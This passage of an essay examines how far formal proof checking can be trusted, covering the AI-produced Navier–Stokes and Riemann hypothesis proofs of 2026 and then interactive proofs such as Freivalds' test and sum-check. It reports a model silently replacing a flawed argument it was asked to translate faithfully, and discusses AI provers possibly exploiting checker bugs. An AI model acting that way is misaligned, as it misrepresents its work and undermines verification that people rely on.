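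Gonthier's first finished version was about "hypermaps", abstract structures that stand in for maps, and it relied on about 5,000 lines of sometimes arcane definitions and theory. A sceptic could skip the proof but would still have to work through the definitions to check that the theorem was about maps. Gonthier therefore proved a further version whose statement relies on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines setting out the properties of the real numbers. A mathematician can read those in an afternoon. She still won't know why four colours are enough, although Gonthier says that formalising the proof taught him a lot about its structure.

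### What a formal check leaves on trust

Anyone who accepts the four colour theorem or the Kepler conjecture because a proof assistant has checked it relies on the following:

- The axioms have to be consistent. If they contradict each other, the rules allow a proof of anything. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so confidence in the axioms comes from long use and from the arguments of logicians.
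- The kernel has to apply its rules correctly. *Coq Coq Correct!*, a 2020 paper by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's. Speed also has a price here, because Gonthier's computations use a fast evaluator that belongs to the part of Coq one has to trust.
- The compiler, which translates the kernel into machine instructions, has to do so faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 how someone could rig a compiler to insert a flaw that appears nowhere in the source code.
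- The hardware has to compute correctly. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made mistakes in division.
- The formal statement has to be faithful, which means that it says what people take the theorem to say.

Checking a stored proof with a second kernel, written by other people in another programming language and run on another make of processor, can reduce the risk from the kernel, the compiler and the hardware. A false theorem would then be accepted only if both checks failed on the same step. The experts at Sally Clark's trial lacked this independence, which is easier to arrange for programs than for expert witnesses.

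Checking faithfulness still takes a person who understands both the mathematics and the formal language. Flyspeck needed such checking even between parts of its proof. The team proved one large component, a classification of the possible arrangements, in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated its statement into HOL Light by hand. Neither kernel checked the translation. Andrew Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) discusses whether mathematical culture is unavoidably part of accepting a proof, however foolproof the system, and in choosing definitions it clearly is. Mathematicians had agreed for a century on what a map and a colouring are, so Gonthier's 140 lines could be checked against that shared understanding. For a theorem about objects defined last month, perhaps only a handful of people could tell whether the formal definitions are right.

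## The AI proofs of 2026: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Hales and Gonthier each spent years turning proofs that people had already written in prose into formal ones. AI systems now write the prose and the formal proof together, or leave out the prose. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, consisting of a paper and Lean code. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Apart from a four-page note, it was all Lean code. Both problems were among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. In both cases people confirmed that the formal proof was valid while mathematicians were still struggling to follow it.

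### OpenAI's paper and OpenAI's code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In its paper, OpenAI claims to construct a flow that blows up. The next day, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI had put the whole result into Lean.

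The code is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. According to the magazine, mathematicians still dispute whether the theorem answers the question posed in the prize problem, and a proof checker can't settle that dispute.

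Another doubt is whether the code supports the paper's written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found places where the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. Because the paper and code came out together, readers could easily take the code as evidence that the written argument is correct.

### A false factorisation that became a valid proof

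They introduce the problem with a school-level theorem: if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. The theorem is true, but they deliberately wrote a bad proof, in which they factorise *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claim that both factors are nonnegative. Multiplying out gives *x*³ + *x*² − *x* − 1, not *p*(*x*). The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1.

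They gave this argument to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. A Lean proof of this kind can be very short:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
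  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The tactic "ring" proves an identity by multiplying out both sides and comparing them. It would fail on the false factorisation in the third line, and Lean would report an error. So no faithful translation of the bad proof could have compiled, and Astra could provide the working code it was asked for only by changing the argument. A user who checked only that the code compiled might have concluded that his own proof was right.

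Correct proofs can also change in translation. If a square table of numbers is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row *i* and column *j* equals the one in row *j* and column *i*, then multiplying the table by itself as a matrix gives a result whose diagonal entries add up to zero or more. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a written proof that changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of the table remain, and then adds up their squares. Astra skipped the change of coordinates and added up the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), the written argument gives 5 + 5 and Astra's gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both totals are 10 and both arguments are sound, but they are different arguments, so each has to be checked separately.

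### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper starts with a smooth function *F* of two variables that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and has an average of zero. The task is to find another repeating function *φ* whose rate of change along the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1) is *F*, and to bound the derivatives of *φ* using those of *F*.

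The usual method splits *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), a pair of whole numbers. Dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂ gives the matching wave in *φ*. Because √2 is irrational, this divisor is never zero for the waves that matter, but it can be small. It is about 0.071 for (5, −2) and 0.029 (ignoring the sign) for (12, −5). In the worst case, the division enlarges a wave by a factor proportional to |*k*|, the size of the frequency.

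To bound *φ*, we need the waves in *F* to shrink quickly as the frequency grows. Each further derivative of *F* that we can bound makes them shrink by another factor of |*k*|. Suppose we want to bound *m* derivatives of *φ* and have bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*.

1. The waves in *F* shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4).
2. The division costs one factor of |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of *φ* costs *m* more. This leaves 1/|*k*|³.
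3. The number of waves with frequency of size about *r* is proportional to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³, or 1/*r*², over *r* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. That sum is finite, which proves the bound.

With only *m* + 3 derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of 1/*r*, which grows without limit, so this argument needs at least *m* + 4. The Lean code uses *m* + 5, which also gives a finite sum but makes the lemma weaker, since it requires more of *F*. The functions in question have derivatives of every order, so the rest of the proof can often still use the weaker lemma, and the code's final theorem did pass.

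The paper and the code differ more in an estimate that helps to show that two solutions of the equations must coincide. The paper bounds an effect of the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the bound in the code also involves how steeply that difference varies. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about one of the operators it uses, whereas the code combines an easier fact about the same operator with an inequality whose bound includes an extra derivative.

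When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about these two passages, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. Checking the paper and the code by hand took them much longer, and they have not checked the rest this way. They expect similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

### What the code vouches for

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called "autoformalisation". In the easier task, someone has already translated a theorem correctly into Lean, and an AI system has to find a formal proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the harder task, the system has to translate an entire text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing its content. Code that compiles shows that the system has succeeded at the easier task and that the theorem is proved, but it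 doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

One would expect these mismatches from the way such a system works. It writes a candidate Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts a version. No step compares the accepted version with the written proof, and if the written proof contains a mistake, Lean can accept only a proof that departs from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not help, since somebody would then have to check that translation.

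Bastounis and colleagues go further, arguing that no algorithm can do the harder job in general. Some texts contain ambiguities that can be resolved only by solving a mathematical problem. They rank the general task as harder than the halting problem, that of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. But their result is about handling every possible text, and a specialist with both documents can often tell whether they agree, as the three did for Lemma 8.6.

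The start-up Axiom Math has attempted something close to the harder job. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company's AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Other mathematicians are supposed to build on this translation, so each Lean definition should match the one in the book, but the code can compile even if some don't.

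None of this suggests that OpenAI's theorem is false. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The company says the code formalises "the results presented in" its paper, and a defender could reply that the main result is the one that matters. Even so, the paper has no more support than any other unrefereed manuscript. A mathematician who needs Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives cannot cite the code for it, and someone who reads the paper to learn how a fluid blows up may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

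Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted a 79-page paper on 20 November on the same problem, in which a fluid blows up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) pointed out that, according to their own repository, they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. Until they release it, other people can't do the check it is meant to make easy.

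### Several hundred more manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger batch of results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts, while Mehta reports 719. According to The Next Web, many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors.

How far a reader can rely on one of these manuscripts therefore depends on whether it comes with Lean code. If it does, she can have the proof of the main theorem checked, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the theorem that the manuscript announces. There are hundreds of these statements to read, many probably on subjects that few people know well. If there is no code, she has to follow the argument herself or trust OpenAI.

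If specialists read 30 of the unformalised manuscripts, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of all the manuscripts were wrong. That would help OpenAI's critics judge the model's overall reliability. It would help a mathematician less, because she usually needs one particular theorem, and the specialists would probably not have read the manuscript that proves it.

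OpenAI has released even less about another of the Millennium problems. It says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe elementary particles, exists in the mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long and the company has not published it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Without access to the proof, everyone else can only assess how reliable the company and the committee are.

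### The Riemann hypothesis and how Alpöge says he proved it

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum, 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which is finite when *s* is greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann used an extension of it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 he conjectured that at every other zero the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2.

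The zeros matter because they determine how evenly the primes are spread. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, with an error of 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976 limits the error at a trillion to at most about 1.1 million. It similarly limits the error for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

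*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from Alpöge's note, which briefly describes the discovery. Alpöge started from a known proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. He and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain about √*X* lifts long, which Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He had steered the work towards the right setting, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

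Readers have to take this history largely on trust. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* observes that the published documents contain no protocol the public could follow to reproduce the result. Alpöge's announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. These facts bear on how much credit Claude deserves but not on whether to accept the theorem, because other people can check the code.

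### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said in a joint statement that Alpöge's proof had passed all four checks. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks.

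The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland compiled every file without an error. Within a day, dozens of others had also compiled the library, and all obtained the same export, a single file containing the raw proof without the tactics and programs that generated it.

Compiling alone would not have been enough. Lean is also a programming language, so a library can include code that runs while it compiles, and a malicious author might use such code to interfere with the check. The export contains nothing that can run, so code in the original library cannot interfere with checkers that read only the export.

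The statement was easier to trust than those in OpenAI's manuscripts, because Alpöge had not written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib when nobody yet had a proof. Spread over a few lines, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
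    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that a complex number *s* has real part 1/2 if the zeta function is zero at *s*, *s* is not a negative even integer, and *s* is not 1. The last condition would normally be unnecessary, because the zeta function has no value at 1. But Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at that point and the statement excludes it.

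Adding the condition that the real part of *s* is greater than 1 would have made the theorem trivial, since mathematicians have long known that the zeta function has no zeros there. Changing the definition of "riemannZeta" somewhere in the 17 million lines could also have made the theorem worthless without altering its text. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and uses only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

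Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. If an author leaves a gap in a proof and has Lean accept it for now, the gap appears in the list as an additional axiom. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms in the list for this proof. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets one choose an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets one treat things as equal after declaring them equivalent, as when the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 count as one number. Nearly all of Mathlib depends on the same three axioms.

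Several programs then checked the proof independently of one another.

| Checker | What sets it apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Written in Rust | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
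| Lean's official kernel | The one that ordinary users rely on | Named in the joint statement as having checked the export |

Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). He also rebuilt the library on an isolated system, and Xataka reports that the result was byte-for-byte identical to the original. So the file the checkers read came from the published code and was not affected by anything on a particular person's computer.

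### How sure the checks make anyone

On the day of the announcement, before the results were in, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* His one caution was that a Lean check has to verify the right statement. The referees of the Kepler conjecture had given almost the same figure after spending four years on the text. After running his own checks, Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at roughly zero.

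Understanding AI claims that the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time, but it could also be wrong if the axioms contradict each other or if Mathlib's definitions fail to describe the zeta function. Experts had examined those definitions, and HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof would yield other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because the familiar consequences would probably not follow from a faulty definition of the zeta function.

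All the checkers read the same exported file, but this does no harm, unlike the shared bubble chamber in the charm experiment. If the exporting program had garbled something and the checkers still found a valid proof of the correct statement in the file, the statement would still be proved.

Bugs in a checker matter more when an AI system has written the proof. A human author who makes a mistake is unlikely to hit on a pattern that a faulty kernel wrongly accepts. A system that tries millions of steps and keeps whatever the kernel accepts might well find one, without any intention to cheat. More capable systems will search more widely, which weakens the old argument that users would have noticed a serious bug by now.

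This is why it helps to have checkers that people have proved sound. Mint (2026) names con-leche and con-ron as the two with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. Readers must also trust that somebody checked the soundness proofs correctly, but these are far shorter than the argument about the zeros.

The certified result is slightly broader than the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland checked five theorems, which, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), include the same claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. They don't include even broader versions of the hypothesis, which Alpöge said he expected to follow.

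### The 250,000 pages

The theorem survived every check, but a less important claim, about the length of the proof, spread unchecked. Alpöge wrote in his note that he had released only Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable, and added in a footnote that he had "amused" himself and "hit 250,000+ pages". Newspapers repeated the figure. In December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave it as the length of the solution. By then Alpöge had said it was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, and had apologised for the confusion.

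A rough comparison would have raised doubts. Axiom's translation of the Stacks Project has about 2,100 lines of Lean per page of the book. At that rate, 17.4 million lines correspond to some 8,300 pages. The true page count could be very different, because Alpöge concedes that his code is "full of garbage" and that much of it may be unnecessary. But few people had a reason to make this calculation, and the claimed figure came from the one person who seemed certain to know.

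### Whether a proof that nobody understands is a proof

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) object to the proof itself, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on. Mathematicians often rely on one another's word, but a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on testimony, because in principle anyone can check it alone. On this view, 17 million lines that no one can read do not serve the purpose of a proof.

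Hardwig thought that a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence. Unlike in the charm measurement, the chain in Alpöge's case ends with programs, which both he and the people who certified his proof rely on. None of these people can give the reasons why the hypothesis is true, so it is hard to say that even the group as a whole knows those reasons.

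But a reader who runs a checker doesn't need to take anyone's word for the theorem. She can download the library, compile it and pass the export to a checker she chose herself. Because a kernel is short, she could also understand the checker completely and carry out any single step of it by hand. By the standard Burge used to defend Appel and Haken, people can therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though they don't know why.

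De Toffoli and Duede's definition doesn't imply that the hypothesis might be false. They describe the usual view that intelligible proofs are convincing because someone could formalise them, and suggest that mathematicians may now have to work out what they want from a proof. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, makes a similar point by comparing Alpöge's proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest. She writes that the flight would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering.

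Her comparison works for people who climb because they enjoy it, but less well for people who need something at the summit. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026). The mathematicians who proved them needed only to know that the assumption holds, so a certificate is enough for them.

The certificate adds less for most other mathematicians, who had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao said in March, months before the proof, that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing areas. The code may contain such an idea. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many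 ideas that people had already toyed with, whereas Alpöge's looks completely different at first glance. But nobody can use the idea elsewhere until someone extracts it from the code.

Formal checking can help with that work too. De Moura recalls that when he was at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. That cost has since fallen sharply. He says that in April Buzzard laughed when people asked whether AI would help with his five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and that months later an AI system formalised it in 11 days. De Moura also says that when people write to Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check it in Lean first. Experts can then spend their time on arguments they know to be correct, an advantage Kempe's readers did not have.

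Another recent attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows what mathematicians have to do without a formal check. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, an unfinished proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. It runs to about 940 pages, and he had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad calls it credible and without major gaps, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, so an outsider should give his opinion somewhat less weight. Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission. Specialists will have to read it page by page, and they may find a fatal mistake, but if they don't, they will understand why the hypothesis is true.

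### Who will explain the proofs, and who gets the prize

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft exposition of the methods in Alpöge's proof, according to unwire.hk. Alpöge wants to simplify the argument himself and expects it to become much shorter. Tao said on the day of the announcement that digesting the proof would take some time. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August 2026 essay, he had called on mathematicians to reward the people who do this digesting.

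The rewards now go mainly to whoever proves a theorem first. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that universities should give less weight to the number of results and more to judgement about which ones matter. This seems right if AI systems keep producing correct theorems faster than people can read them. Buzzard told the Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October that the AI laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

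The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not award the prize before late 2028 even if a journal accepted the proof at once. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided what to do.

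## Interactive proofs: how a weak checker tests a strong prover

The programs that accepted Alpöge's proof had to go through all of it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have had another way to check a claim, in which a checker asks the prover randomly chosen questions. If the claim is false, the prover is very unlikely to keep answering correctly. The checker can therefore become convinced of an answer she could never have computed, even if she has much less computing power than the prover and does not trust him.

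Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, called this an interactive proof. They compared an ordinary proof, which can be "written down in a book", with one that can be "explained in class", where listeners ask about whatever troubles them and the lecturer need not answer every possible question in advance. László Babai independently proposed a similar system the same year. In his version, Merlin, who has unlimited intellect, must convince King Arthur, who does not trust him. Babai and Moran (1988) describe a proof as "a process of convincing a distrustful party". They observe that when a rumour spreads that some student has proved P = NP, people ask whether the complexity theorist Richard Karp has seen the proof and hardly ever ask for the student's name.

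### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof has two parties. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The checker can toss coins, but her working time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. They exchange messages, and then she accepts or rejects. The procedure must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the procedure will very probably get her to accept it.
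- Soundness: if the claim is false, she will very probably reject it, whatever the prover does.

A useful procedure must be both complete and sound, since a checker could achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. In *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) allows a probability of up to 1/3 for each kind of error, rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one, and explains that the exact figure hardly matters because the checker can repeat the procedure. If true claims always pass, she can reject at the first failure, and running the procedure 13 times brings the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million.

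The words "whatever the prover does" cover a prover who has studied the procedure, owns every computer on Earth and wants to deceive the checker. According to Goldwasser and her colleagues, the checker needs to trust only the randomness of her own coin tosses. She can ignore the prover's credentials, motives and track record, which a juror would have to weigh.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977, before anyone had defined interactive proofs, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the multiplication of two matrices. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone claims that *A* times *B* is the matrix *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50. The checker can find out that *C* is wrong without working out the product:

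1. She picks two random digits, each 0 or 1, and writes them as a column. Suppose she gets (1, 1).
2. She multiplies *B* by the column, which gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8), or (11, 15).
3. She multiplies *A* by that result, which gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60), or (41, 93).
4. She multiplies *C* by the original column, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51), or (41, 94).

If *C* were the product, the last two results would be equal. With the column (1, 0) they would both have been (19, 43), and she would have missed the error, because the 0 cancels the second column of *C*. Of the four possible columns, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

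No wrong answer has a better chance of passing than this, however large the matrices. If an entry of *C* is wrong, changing only the random digit that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in that row by exactly the size of the error, so the discrepancy can't be zero both times. At least half of all possible columns therefore expose the mistake, and twenty independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

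For matrices this small, the test saves no work. But for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take at most three million each, or about 6 per cent as many in total. Thaler notes that even the fastest known way to multiply large matrices, which is too complicated to be practical, is slower in principle than the test.

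Multiplying ½ by itself twenty times is legitimate here, unlike Meadow's squaring of 1 in 8,543, because the checker makes her rounds independent by picking fresh digits for each. She would still commit the prosecutor's fallacy if she mistook the one-in-a-million chance that a wrong matrix passes for the chance that a matrix that has passed is wrong. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 matrices from a supplier are wrong. Out of a billion, up to about 950 wrong ones would pass along with the million right ones, so roughly one in a thousand of those that passed could be wrong. Ten more rounds would reduce that to one in a million.

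Babai and Moran thought that mathematicians should take such evidence seriously. Their example is a test that exposes a non-prime number more than half the time. If a 300-digit number passes 1,000 rounds, they consider it "much safer" to call the number prime than to assert the four colour theorem, which nobody had yet checked formally. The chance that a non-prime would pass is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, less than the chance that cosmic rays would change the critical bits in the computer. That figure covers only bad luck in the random choices. A mistake in the program that runs the test is far more likely, and further rounds would not reveal it.

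### Why a random question finds a single error

If one entry in a matrix of a million is wrong, checking a single random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Freivalds' test does much better because it adds up whole rows, so one wrong entry spoils about half of all the possible sums. Thaler describes a stronger way of spreading errors, which works on any list of numbers. It treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial, so (2, 1, 1) becomes 2 + *x* + *x*² and (2, 1, 0) becomes 2 + *x*. It then evaluates the polynomial at every whole number *x* from 0 to 10, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

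The two lists differ in one place out of three, but the two rows of values differ in ten places out of eleven, and agree only at *x* = 0. They agree so rarely because, when all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power in them) have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the prime is much larger than *d*, someone who compares the polynomials at one random point will therefore almost certainly notice a difference.

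The same idea makes it possible to catch a single bad line in a long proof, which a random sample of lines would usually miss. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a result from the early 1990s, shows that an author can rewrite any fully detailed proof in a redundant format in which a mistake anywhere shows up almost everywhere. Thaler compares the reader of such a proof to a lazy referee who inspects a few random words and can still be highly confident. The theorem would not have helped the referees of the Kepler conjecture, because Hales would first have needed a fully detailed proof, which a kernel can check line by line.

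### Two balls and two graphs

The checker could have done the matrix multiplication herself, given time. Questions can also convince her of something she cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand and lets him look. Then she puts her hands behind her back, tosses a coin that he can't see, and swaps the balls if it lands heads. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

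If the colours differ, he will be right every time. If the balls are exactly alike, he can only guess and will be right half the time, so he has less than one chance in a million of giving twenty correct answers in a row. After twenty correct answers she has excellent reason to think that the balls differ, though they still look the same to her. But he might have noticed a scratch, so she can conclude that they differ in colour only if she ruled out every other difference beforehand.

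Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), use this pattern for a problem about graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of the first can turn it into the second. Such a relabelling is a certificate that they are isomorphic. Showing that they are not would require ruling out every relabelling, and graphs with 20 dots have about 2.4 billion billion. No one knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

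The checker can do without one. She tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph she chose. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph can only have come from one of them, and a powerful enough prover can work out which. If they are isomorphic, it is equally likely to have come from either, so no amount of computing power can give him more than a one in two chance of answering correctly.

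One such pair is a hexagon and two separate triangles. Each has six dots and six lines, and two lines meet at every dot, so a list of the dots and their numbers of lines would not distinguish them. However the checker scrambles the labels, the triangles remain in two pieces and the hexagon in one, so the prover always answers correctly. (A checker could see this for herself with six dots. For large graphs there may be no such easy sign.)

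Goldwasser and her colleagues had used the same idea in 1985 to prove that a number is not a square, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. For example, among numbers that share no factor with 15, every square leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 15. To test the claim that 2 is not a square, the checker squares a random one of these numbers, doubles the result if her coin lands heads, and sends the prover the remainder. The prover can tell whether she doubled, because doubling gives 2 or 8. If the claim were about 4, which is a square, she would multiply by 4 instead, and the remainder would be 1 or 4 either way, so the prover could only guess. Anyone can list the squares for 15, but nobody knows an efficient way to recognise them when the divisor has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret.

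In all these tests the checker hides her coin, but Arthur tosses his in the open. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any test with secret coins can be replaced by one with public coins, though the checker must do more work and exchange a few more messages with the prover. The replacement has to be a different test, because a prover who saw the colour-blind woman's coin could answer correctly even if the balls were the same.

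### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much more general method in 1989. It lets a prover convince a checker of the sum of a polynomial's values when there are far too many values for the checker to add up. ZKProof (2020) calls it the only "hammer" that a designer of efficient interactive proofs needs.

A small example uses remainders after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* add up to 4 when *x* and *y* each run over 0 and 1. The claim is true because the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

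1. The prover leaves the first variable open, calls it *X*, and adds up over *y* only. He gets *X* + 3*X*, and sends 4*X*.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1. The results, 0 and 4, add up to the claimed 4. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and works out that 4*X* is 20 there.
3. The prover now has to justify the 20. He fixes *x* at 5, leaves the second variable open as *Y*, and sends 5 + 10*Y*.
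4. The checker puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 5 and 15, which add up to 20. She picks another random number, say 7, and works out that 5 + 10*Y* is 75 there.
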